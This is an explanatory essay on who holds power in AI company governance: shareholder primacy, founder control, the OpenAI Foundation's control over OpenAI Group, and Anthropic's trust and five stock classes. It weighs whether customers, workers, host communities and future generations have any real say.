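# Stakeholder representation in AI company governance: who votes in a crisis and who has no direct voice

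## How AI companies make decisions and whom those decisions affect

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who runs a company, who can replace those people, and whose interests they have to weigh. Stakeholder representation is the part of governance that concerns whether and how people other than the owners, such as customers, employees, neighbours or the wider public, have a say in what a company does. These questions are old in business law, but they are more pressing for companies that develop artificial intelligence, because some of these companies have made a promise to all of humanity in their founding documents and have also taken very large sums from investors.

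OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the purpose of its work is the "long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). SpaceX, the rocket company that merged with the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June of that year (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years.

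### Shareholders, directors and managers

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, whose corporate law sets out a chain of command. People who buy shares become part-owners and elect a board of directors. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* puts the business under the board's direction, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without a reason. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and other managers hire staff and decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge.

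Shareholders do not give orders to an AI company. An investor with a tenth of the company's shares cannot tell it to delay a new model, but she can vote for directors who might.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for another's benefit rather than one's own. In Delaware, this duty consists of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the corporation and keeping self-interest out of the decision, and care, which means informing oneself properly before deciding. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision that a board without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out to be unwise. Courts will therefore seldom rule on whether an AI company should have released a particular system, so such decisions depend much more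 on who picks the directors.

A shareholder's voting power depends on share classes, which are categories of stock with their own voting and economic rights. Each share carries one vote by default, but the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* allows a company to issue classes with full, limited or no voting powers. Facebook and Google used this rule to give their founders shares with ten votes each, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*, an entry in an online law textbook. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

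Anthropic has separated voting control from financial ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single founders' share that earns nothing but carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and an independent trust that elects a majority of the board. According to the filing, buyers of the ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

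Nonprofit control and public benefit corporation (PBC) status are both attempts to tie a company to something besides profit. Under nonprofit control, an organisation with no owners to enrich has the right to appoint a business's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation has that right over the for-profit OpenAI Group, although it held only 26% of the stock when the present structure took effect in October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs.

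### Five groups and a decision that touches each

Customers depend on what a company is willing to sell them. When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped selling facial recognition to police forces in 2020, the police lost a product. The people whose faces the police would have scanned also had an interest in these decisions, though they had never been customers.

Workers are affected by decisions about their jobs and how the technology they build is used. Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after a dispute over publishing a paper critical of the company's research on large language models.

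A host community consists of the people who live near a data centre or share its power grid and water supply. xAI chose Memphis, Tennessee, for its Colossus data centre in 2024 and installed gas turbines there to help power it. Exhaust from the turbines enters the air that residents breathe, whether or not they use the company's chatbot.

Mission beneficiaries are the people a company's stated purpose is to serve, which for OpenAI and Anthropic means everyone. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring affected them because it fixed how much of the company would belong to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that exists for their sake, but no member of the public had a vote on the terms. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, a dispute covered in Transformer's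 *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI responded that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's value rises far enough.

The decision that matters most to future generations is probably how thoroughly a company checks a new model for catastrophic risks before releasing it, when a competitor may release first. If a catastrophe were bad enough, most of the loss would fall on people who never got to live or who inherited a much worse world.

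People and companies can belong to several stakeholder groups at once. Many AI workers own shares in their employer. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it finance to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). When a supplier of that size objects to a decision and gets its way, it is hard to tell whether its influence came from its role as supplier, financier or shareholder.

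### Six kinds of power

A vote is a right, written into a charter, contract or law, to elect or remove directors or to approve a decision. How much influence it gives depends on who holds the other votes. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys the ways different people can influence an AI company, and its examples of shareholder action are mostly failures. Investors at Alphabet asked for a board committee on risks to society and lost, partly because the founders, who held most of the votes, did not support it. The paper also cites a count of activist investor campaigns across all industries, which found that 205 campaigns in 2019 won 76 board seats. Shareholder resolutions, the most common tool, are generally only advisory even when they pass.

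A veto lets its holder block a decision but not make a different one. Delaware law gives shareholders a veto over some major transactions by requiring their consent as well as the board's. The OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan. That power would not let the Foundation's board design a safer model, though the prospect of a halt might persuade managers to build one.

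Suing requires standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. A customer can sue over a broken contract, an employee over an unlawful dismissal, and a neighbour over pollution, because each claim concerns the person's own injury. A claim that directors neglected their duties is different. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders". Public benefit corporation (PBC) status requires directors to weigh more interests, but it does not extend the right to sue them beyond stockholders.

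Most other powers depend on information, because people can't object to a plan they haven't heard of. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it. Employees learn more just by working at the company. In 2018 someone, probably a Google employee, told the news site Gizmodo about the company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video. More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter of protest, and Google's management later announced that it would leave the project. Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe a similar sequence with Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google dropped after a leak and a letter with over 1,000 signatures.

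The number of employees who sign a protest letter does not predict whether the protest succeeds. About 6,000 Amazon employees asked the company to stop using AI for oil extraction, and a shareholder resolution made the same request, but Amazon continued. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often protest works. They also don't separate the effect of the employees' letters from that of the press coverage.

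In a consultation, managers ask for people's views but can ignore them. Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, followed its ethics board's advice not to sell them facial recognition. Google set up an external advisory council on advanced technology but soon disbanded it amid an outcry over its membership.

Most stakeholders can, in principle, leave. Investors can sell, workers can resign and customers can switch, but leaving has drawbacks for all of them. A customer has to learn a new product, move her files and perhaps give up a network that her friends or colleagues use. A resident beside a data centre has to move house. AI researchers were in a strong position in 2021 because they were scarce, but Cihon, Schuett and Baum warned that this influence could fade if universities trained more researchers or demand fell. The threat to leave is a form of informal power, the ability to change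 a decision without a vote, and it can outweigh a formal right. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to quit.

For a typical American AI company, the six powers fall roughly as follows. Shareholders are included for comparison.

| Group | Vote | Veto | Sue | Information | Consultation | Leave |
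|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Yes, unless their class has none | Over some major transactions | Yes, including over directors' duties | Yes, by law | At annual meetings | Sell the shares |
| Customers | No | No | Over contracts and injuries | Contract terms, public disclosures | If the company chooses | Switch, at some cost |
| Workers | Rarely, except under codetermination | Rarely | Over employment rights | Inside knowledge | If the company chooses | Resign |
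| Host communities | No | Sometimes, through local permits | Over pollution and permits | Public permit records | Sometimes, at public hearings | Only by moving |
| Mission beneficiaries | No | Not themselves | Rarely over the mission | Whatever is public | If the company chooses | No |
| Future generations | No | No | Not themselves | No | No | No |

Unlike the United States, Germany has codetermination, a legal system in which employees elect some members of the board. Anthropic's filing does, however, provide for a special class of employee stock with votes on certain limited matters.

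### Being affected and being able to act

The usual definition of a stakeholder, from the management scholar R. Edward Freeman in 1984, is "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" an organisation's pursuit of its objectives. A stakeholder need only meet one of these conditions. The definition therefore includes a newspaper that can affect an AI company without being much affected by it, as well as a child born in 2090 who may be greatly affected by the company but cannot influence it.

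Cihon, Schuett and Baum quote this definition but cover only the half about people who can act on a company, for whom they suggest "actors" as the more precise word. They place future generations outside the scope of the paper, except as part of the general public interest. That is reasonable for a survey of ways to influence a company, because future generations have none. But a long list of such ways is not evidence that everyone with something at stake can use one.

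When Anthropic explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it instead distinguished people who have contracts with a company from those who don't. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate contract terms that reflect the burdens the relationship places on them. The general public has no contract, so it cannot charge the company for harm or pay it for benefits. Economists call these effects on outsiders externalities, and Anthropic argued that the larger they are, the less one can expect ordinary corporate governance to serve the people affected. The two tests give different results for a community that hosts a data centre. Most residents have no contract with the owner, so they fail Anthropic's test, yet they can protest, vote in local elections and oppose a permit. Anthropic's test also overstates the bargaining power of a single customer or a junior employee, who mostly has to take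 the terms on offer.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum observe that public pressure and press coverage focus on products already in use, because research and early development are harder to see from outside. If the gravest long-term risks come from choices made during development, outsiders have the least influence over the choices that create them.

### Four views on who should hold power

Some people would leave votes with founders and investors, who built or paid for the company and can hold it to one course, and rely on contracts and public law to protect everyone else. Others want a mission guardian, such as a foundation or trust without an ordinary investor's stake in profits, to choose directors with the company's purpose in mind. Supporters of worker votes would include employees because of what they know and how much they have at risk. Supporters of public participation think people who must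 live with a technology should have a say in decisions about it, whether or not they work for the company or own any of it. These approaches can be combined, and Anthropic already mixes founder control with a mission guardian.

Views differ on who would prevail in a crisis if formal rights conflict with financial pressure and the threat of mass resignation, and on who could sue a company for abandoning its mission. They also differ on how much customers and host communities can gain without a vote, and on whether a trustee, an official or anyone else can credibly speak for people who do not yet exist. Each view also needs a way to check whether the people it is supposed to protect ended up better off.

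## The case for leaving votes with founders and investors

Shareholder primacy is the principle that directors should run a company for its shareholders, who alone elect them. Its most famous defender, the economist Milton Friedman, argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should carry out their wishes. That generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". In Friedman's view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's own interests justify is spending other people's money, through lower dividends, higher prices or lower wages. Friedman likened this to taxation by someone voters had not elected. He also doubted that the money would do much good, because running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation or poverty.

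Friedman accepted that owners may have aims other than profit. If people set up a corporation to run a hospital, he wrote, its manager's objective is to provide the service, and he answers to the people who established it. His argument is therefore consistent with OpenAI and Anthropic having missions. By the same reasoning, though, the people who founded and paid for the company should decide what the mission requires, and outsiders have no claim to a share in that decision.

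### One group to answer to

A board that answers to everyone can justify almost any decision. Suppose an AI company's managers postpone a product and profits fall. If they answer only to shareholders, they have to show that the delay will eventually pay off. If they also answer to customers, workers and the public, they can defend the delay as protecting the public, and they could have defended an early release as serving customers.

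Supporters of stakeholder governance want corporate leaders to weigh the interests of other groups alongside those of shareholders, but they usually let those leaders decide which groups count and how to settle conflicts between them. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that leaders' pay and careers give them strong reasons to look after shareholders and almost none to help anyone else at shareholders' expense. If so, giving leaders wider discretion would mostly make them harder to hold to account.

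Bebchuk and Tallarita say they support the groups without votes. They want governments to protect those groups through labour law, consumer regulation and carbon taxes, and they worry that promises from executives will weaken the demand for such laws. Their main example is an August 2019 statement in which the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, committed its members to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed the companies involved and found that most chief executives had signed without asking their boards, which suggests that those executives did not expect to change how their companies work.

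Some corporate advisers disagreed, including the law firm Wachtell Lipton, which had been urging companies to abandon shareholder primacy for some time before it published *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020). The economist Colin Mayer objected that Bebchuk and Tallarita had asked which arrangement was most profitable, when they should have asked which was best for society. They replied that they were also asking what was best for society, and that stakeholder governance failed by that standard.

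Even if a board should answer to one group, choosing shareholders as that group needs a separate argument. The usual one is that shareholders have the weakest protection. Workers have agreed wages and lenders have agreed interest, while shareholders receive whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, so they bear the loss when less remains than they expected. Hart and Zingales accept this argument in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) and add that workers and customers can leave a company that treats them badly. Shareholders can leave only by selling, at a price that poor management may already have lowered.

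*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) cites a further argument, made by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann in 1996, that shareholders want much the same thing. They all gain from higher profits, so they have relatively little to argue about. A board elected jointly by software engineers, customers and the neighbours of a data centre would have to settle disputes over pay, prices and noise before it could agree on a plan. Those disputes take time, and a faction that wins one can use the company to benefit itself. But Hansmann also thought that where contracts protect another group poorly, a company's founders may do better to give that group control, as they do in a cooperative.

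### What directors obtained when they sold their companies

More than thirty US states passed constituency statutes, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s. These laws allow directors to consider employees, customers, communities and others when deciding whether to sell a company. Labour unions supported them because they feared that new owners would cut jobs.

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines what directors did with this freedom in 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. Each sale was worth at least $50 million and governed by a constituency statute in one of 17 states. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong incentives to raise returns quickly. Earlier research found that employment at public companies fell by 13% over the two years after such a purchase, relative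 to comparable companies. A director who cared about employees would have had good reason to ask for protection for them.

For each sale, Bebchuk and colleagues read the acquisition agreement and the documents shareholders received before voting. The sellers had bargained seriously. The median negotiation lasted almost six months, and the buyer improved its offer in 78% of cases.

| Group | What it received |
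|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median premium of 25% over the earlier share price |
| Executives (whole team) | A median of $13.05 million on their own shares, plus $8.05 million in other payments |
| Non-executive directors (whole group) | A median of $8.12 million on their own shares, plus $0.98 million in other payments |
| Employees | Limits on firing in at most five of the 110 deals; in 68%, a promise to maintain the pay of those kept on, typically for a year |
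| Customers | A promise in one deal to respect the existing privacy policy |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of deals, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |

Even these protections were weak. In 94% of the deals, including every deal that limited firing, the agreement barred employees and other outsiders from enforcing any promise made for their benefit. The purchase of the food company Heinz came with a pledge to keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Heinz's executives had received about $179 million from the deal on top of the gains on their shares.

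Bebchuk and colleagues did not compare these sales with sales in states that had no constituency statute. They argue that they didn't need to, because almost none of the sales included protections, so the laws can't have produced many. That argument is convincing for the sales they studied. It is harder to rule out that directors turned down some buyers for the sake of employees, because those rejected offers would not appear in the sample. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that directors with such concerns could also have accepted a buyer's money and negotiated protections, so at least some of the completed deals should contain them.

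A sale is also unusual because many of the directors are about to leave and will never again need the workforce's goodwill. An AI company that has to keep its researchers from joining a competitor has more reason to treat them well, though this self-interest would help only employees who are hard to replace.

The study is strong evidence against relying on directors' goodwill, but weaker evidence against giving other groups votes, since nobody in these 110 deals had tried that. Hayden and Bodie (2025), in *A Democratic Participation Model for Corporate Governance*, also note that directors face no penalty under constituency statutes for ignoring employees or communities, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Bebchuk and Tallarita. They would extend votes to some other groups that have a strong interest in the company and whose members can be identified in a workable way. The findings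 also cast doubt on public benefit corporations. Their directors are required to weigh other interests, while constituency statutes only permit it, but the people concerned can't enforce that duty either.

### Shareholders who want more than profit

Hart and Zingales accept that companies should serve their shareholders but deny that this always means maximising the share price. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken. They suggest that someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would want a company she partly owns to do the same.

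Friedman would reply that the company should pay the shareholder the profit and let her do good with it herself. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed is separable from the business, as a gift to charity usually is. But many harms result from how a company makes its products. For a shareholder who dislikes plastic waste, cleaning up after the chemical company DuPont would cost far more than it would cost DuPont to produce less of it. Similarly, an investor in an AI company could donate her dividends to safety research, but she could not use them to make a model safer after its release.

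In their 2022 paper, Hart and Zingales give each shareholder a number, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, for how much she cares about a dollar lost by someone else compared with a dollar of her own. Suppose a measure costs the company δ and prevents harm worth h, and a shareholder owns a fraction s of the company. She votes for the measure if

λ × (h − (1 − s)δ) > sδ.

The right-hand side is her own share of the cost. The bracket on the left is the benefit to everyone else, minus what her fellow shareholders pay. Their example is a decision by the retailer Costco to stop raising chickens with antibiotics, which costs 120 and has a human health benefit of 180. If three people each own a third of the company, each would lose 40 while everyone else gained 100 overall, so a shareholder votes yes if her λ is above 0.4. With a hundred equal shareholders, each loses only 1.2, and a λ of about 0.02 is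 enough. When ownership is widely spread, people who care only slightly about others will vote for measures whose benefits exceed their costs.

Shareholders who would vote against a harmful plan might still sell the company to someone who will carry it out. Hart and Zingales showed this in 2017 with the example of a company that can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. A buyer who cares only about money can offer, say, $120 for the clean company and then pollute. Each small shareholder reasons that her own decision to sell won't affect the result, so she takes the money. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". They think it has weakened in the United States, where boards can now usually force a vote before a takeover, and they recommend letting shareholders vote on major policy questions as well.

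Several votes in 2021 have been cited as signs that shareholders do care. A proposal about plastic pollution won 81% at DuPont, and one about climate lobbying won 64% at ExxonMobil. But both proposals asked for disclosure, which costs a company far less than giving up a profitable product. The votes show that investors wanted information, but they are weak evidence of how much money investors would give up.

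Most people who own shares invest through funds, whose managers vote for them and generally aim for the highest financial return. Some fund companies have begun to let investors choose a voting policy, but Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) report in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that only 2% of eligible investors did so in a trial by Vanguard. They suggest training AI models on each investor's stated preferences and letting the models vote. Another proposal would bring together about 150 randomly selected investors to write guidelines for a fund's managers.

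People who own no shares would still have no vote under any of these schemes. In Hart and Zingales's model, harm to them counts only to the extent that shareholders care about it. Shareholders also judge how large the harm is, so if they underestimate what a data centre does to the air in Memphis, the residents cannot correct them by voting.

### Investor control and founder control

The arguments so far mostly support giving investors votes in proportion to the money they have at risk, but founders control several of the largest AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, Alphabet's founders have together held a majority, Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders have kept control through their single founders' share. Microsoft has a single class of common stock and no controlling founder, so its outside shareholders could replace the board if enough of them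 agreed.

Founder control limits what a shareholder proposal can achieve. If every other investor in Meta supported a proposal on AI and Zuckerberg opposed it, the proposal would fail with about 40% of the vote. The published totals therefore understate outside support. A proposal that won 20% at Meta without Zuckerberg's backing would have the support of about half the votes he doesn't control. At Microsoft, a proposal with majority support would pass, though it would usually be only advisory.

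The best argument for founder control is that it can keep a company to a costly commitment. Hart and Zingales list founder control among the ways a founder could protect a clean company from amoral drift, since no buyer can take over a company whose founder refuses to sell control. A founder with a secure majority could delay a risky AI model without worrying that impatient investors would remove her, but she could also release it over their objections.

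Founders' control does not seem to have put investors off. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of unusually promising companies are in a better position to demand control, so these returns don't show that founder control improves performance. They also don't measure how customers or neighbours fared.

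Founder control fits poorly with the theory behind shareholder primacy. Friedman had no objection to a sole proprietor who gave up profit for a cause, because the money was the proprietor's own. A founder who does the same with most of the votes but a minority of the stock is spending mainly other people's money. She is also nearly impossible to remove, and Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that stakeholder governance would create the same problem.

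Hart and Zingales observe that Musk's decision to provide satellite internet to Ukraine after Russia's invasion imposed a cost on SpaceX's minority investors, who might have preferred to rent out the capacity. Refusing would have harmed Musk, and any shareholders who thought helping Ukraine mattered more, in a different way. Hart and Zingales conclude that neither choice was neutral. Under founder control, however, Musk alone decided, and minority investors who disagreed could not overrule him.

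Courts place some limits on controlling founders. The founders of the classified-advertising site craigslist ran it partly as a public service, and eBay, a minority shareholder, sued. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that directors who choose a for-profit structure and accept investors' money must promote the company's value for its stockholders. Public benefit corporations later gave founders a way around that ruling. Hart and Zingales doubt that courts will hold such companies to their stated benefit, because courts rarely overturn directors' decisions even when profit is the only goal.

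### Harms that the law may not reach

Shareholder primacy is fair to everyone else only if rules outside the company protect them well enough. Friedman wanted executives to maximise profit within "the rules of the game", and Bebchuk and Tallarita want those rules to provide the protection that stakeholder governance can't. Relying on outside rules is reasonable for some harms from AI companies. For example, the exhaust from xAI's gas turbines in Memphis comes from a known place and reaches people who live under the governments that regulate it.

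Hart and Zingales identify global harms such as climate change as a weak point in the case for maximising profit, because many governments would have to act together to address them. A company can develop an AI model in California that someone in a second country uses to attack a hospital in a third. The patients have no vote over the laws that bind the developer, and if one government imposes strict rules, the business may move elsewhere.

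Some harms also appear too late for the law to influence the people who caused them. Hart and Zingales recount that in 1984 DuPont could have paid to incinerate PFOA, a toxic chemical, but instead released it into the Ohio River. A shareholder who sold soon afterwards could keep her part of the savings, whatever happened downstream in later decades. An AI company's investors could likewise profit from a rushed release and sell before anyone discovered the damage.

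The size of a possible AI catastrophe also weakens the argument from residual loss. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of harm, its shareholders would bear at most a quarter of it, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. Those shareholders would have had reason to approve gambles that were bad for the world, because they stood to receive all of the profit and only part of the loss.

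Competition could push even conscientious owners the same way. Hart and Zingales describe a company whose only rival uses a cheaper, dirtier method. If the company stays clean, the rival may take the whole market and could then do more damage than the company would have. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would otherwise do. AI developers face much the same choice when a competitor is about to release a similar model with less testing.

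Defenders of shareholder primacy can fairly respond that none of this proves that board seats for other groups would help. An employee representative in San Francisco might care no more than an investor does about a hospital overseas. Bebchuk and Tallarita want inadequate laws improved. But companies lobby the governments that write those laws, and legislation on a new technology may take years. Hart and Zingales argued in 2017 that where political change is hard to achieve, action inside the company is a reasonable substitute. Until the law improves, leaving all the votes with investors means that people it does not protect depend on how much those investors care about strangers, and at Meta largely on how much Zuckerberg does.

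## The case for an independent body that votes for the mission

A company that has promised to benefit humanity could rely on its investors to uphold that promise voluntarily, or it could appoint an independent mission guardian to vote for the mission. Humanity has no vote at shareholders' meetings, so the guardian votes on its behalf and is supposed to choose directors who will take the company's purpose seriously.

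Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must by law balance profit against other interests. But if investors elect all of them, a director who delays a profitable release for the public's sake may lose her seat at the next election. The argument for a guardian, an independent body that votes for the mission, is that directors would no longer depend only on investors to keep their seats.

In the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter's sale to Elon Musk as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations, but whether they would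 have wanted to depends largely on who put them on the board.

A guardian's right to elect directors also lasts longer than a slogan, because the guardian can still use it after the founders have changed their minds or left. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

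### Anthropic's reasons for creating a trust

Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* why Anthropic wanted an independent body to protect its mission. They designed and drafted the trust as the company's outside lawyers, so they know its purpose well but are not neutral about how well it works. They say Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that laws and social norms did not yet restrain its developers as they restrain the makers of other powerful technologies. Until laws and norms do, much of the restraint has to come from inside the company.

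Anthropic became a PBC and then added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees can elect directors. An ordinary trust exists for named people or a defined group, such as someone's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim rather than particular beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers so that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people it materially affects. A purpose trust suits a mission guardian because nobody could list all of humanity as beneficiaries, let alone consult them. But it also leaves no beneficiary who can go to court if the trustees do a poor job.

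The trustees have a duty to combine profit with the mission. Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together, and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A trustee who accepts that reasoning might support an early release, on the grounds that a company that falls behind will have no influence over how others behave. The trustees' view of a risky launch would therefore depend on their beliefs about competition as well as on the trust's purpose.

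Supporters of guardians stress financial independence above all. Suppose releasing a model three months early would add 5% to the value of a company worth $1 trillion. An investor with 1% of the stock would gain $500 million, while a trustee with no shares would gain nothing, so she can consider the safety evidence without that temptation. She would also lose no money if she blocked a harmless product. Investors lose money from excessive caution and from some kinds of recklessness, while either mistake would affect a trustee only through her reputation and her conscience.

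### The OpenAI Foundation

The body that votes for OpenAI's mission is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which also owns a large part of the company. When the present structure took effect, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's stock and Microsoft held about 27%. If shareholders had elected directors in proportion to their stock, neither could have chosen the board alone, and Microsoft would have had slightly more say than the Foundation.

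The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which lets it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them. The Foundation's board therefore decides who sits on the company's board, which chooses the chief executive. Other investors can together own three-quarters of the company without appointing any directors.

The Foundation also has more direct power over products through its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models and can require changes or halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California confirmed this power in the conditions they attached to the restructuring. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the four-member committee when the structure took effect. He told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask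 OpenAI to delay a release until the company had made particular safety improvements. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. If the committee has never stopped a model, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it had no need to or was unwilling to.

At the start, the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group had nearly the same members. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sat on both. Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, though he could attend its meetings as an observer. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year.

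Shared membership keeps the Foundation's directors informed about which models are nearly ready, what the tests found and how much money the company has left. A separate charity board might have to rely on summaries from the managers it is supposed to check. But the Foundation's main power is to remove the company's directors, and with nearly identical boards, using that power means directors must dismiss themselves or their colleagues. If the company's board approved a dangerous release, mostly the same people would review that decision for the Foundation. Kolter's position outside the company's board helps with safety reviews, but he can't outvote the other directors on his own.

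The Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates another difficulty. In October 2025, the stake was worth $130 billion, so a safety decision that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost the charity about $13 billion. Unlike ordinary investors, the directors could not have kept that money for themselves, but they might honestly believe that $13 billion of charitable work would do more good than a three-month delay. The charity also depends more on the business it oversees as its plans grow.

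### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic gave its guardian no such stake. The company has had five classes of common stock since it listed its shares in November 2026, and three of them carry votes but no claim on profits. Anthropic described the classes in its October filing, and Zinner confirmed the main voting rights from the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | What its holders vote on |
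|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Yes | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
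| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | The election and removal of most directors |

Share class letters mean different things at different companies. OpenAI's Class N stock gives the OpenAI Foundation control of the company's board, while Anthropic's Class N stock gives its holders a financial stake but almost no votes.

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. A pension fund that owned 10% of all Class A shares would have 10% of 49.9%, or 4.99%, of the general vote. If it proposed that Anthropic publish more about its safety testing and every other Class A owner agreed, the proposal would get 49.9%, and the founders could still defeat it with 50.1%. If Anthropic sold more Class A shares, the fund's portion of the vote would shrink and the founders' would stay the same, because new stock doesn't dilute Class F.

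That example overstates the outside investors' voting power because it treats the founders and the owners of Class A shares as separate groups. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or nearly 1.7 billion in all. That is roughly a tenth of the company, since the 846.8 million Class N shares that Anthropic has put into a charitable fund are about 5% of it. If the founders all voted their Class A shares the same way as their Class F share, they would add at least four or five percentage points to their 50.1%.

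The founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but their control doesn't depend on keeping it. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of her shares and still have a say over Class F. This separates control from wealth, as the LTBT does, but only in part, because a founder who kept 2% would still own about 4.8 million shares, worth some $400 million at the offer price of $83.

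Seven people jointly control the Class F share: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, so any four can direct the whole 50.1% (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at the company since January 2021 but is not one of the seven.

If the remaining founders can't reach a majority, their votes follow the split among Class A votes. Seven founders who all vote on a yes-or-no question can't deadlock, but if one had left, the other six could tie three to three. If 70% of Class A votes then favoured a proposal, Class A would contribute 34.93 percentage points and the founders' share another 35.07, for a total of 70%. The pension fund's 10% of Class A therefore counts as 10% of the result during a deadlock, about double its usual weight.

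Class F keeps its full voting weight until the number of founders in the group has stayed below three for 90 days, and then it disappears. If three founders remained and the majority rule still applied, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. Once Class F disappeared, Class A owners would hold the entire general vote and could elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

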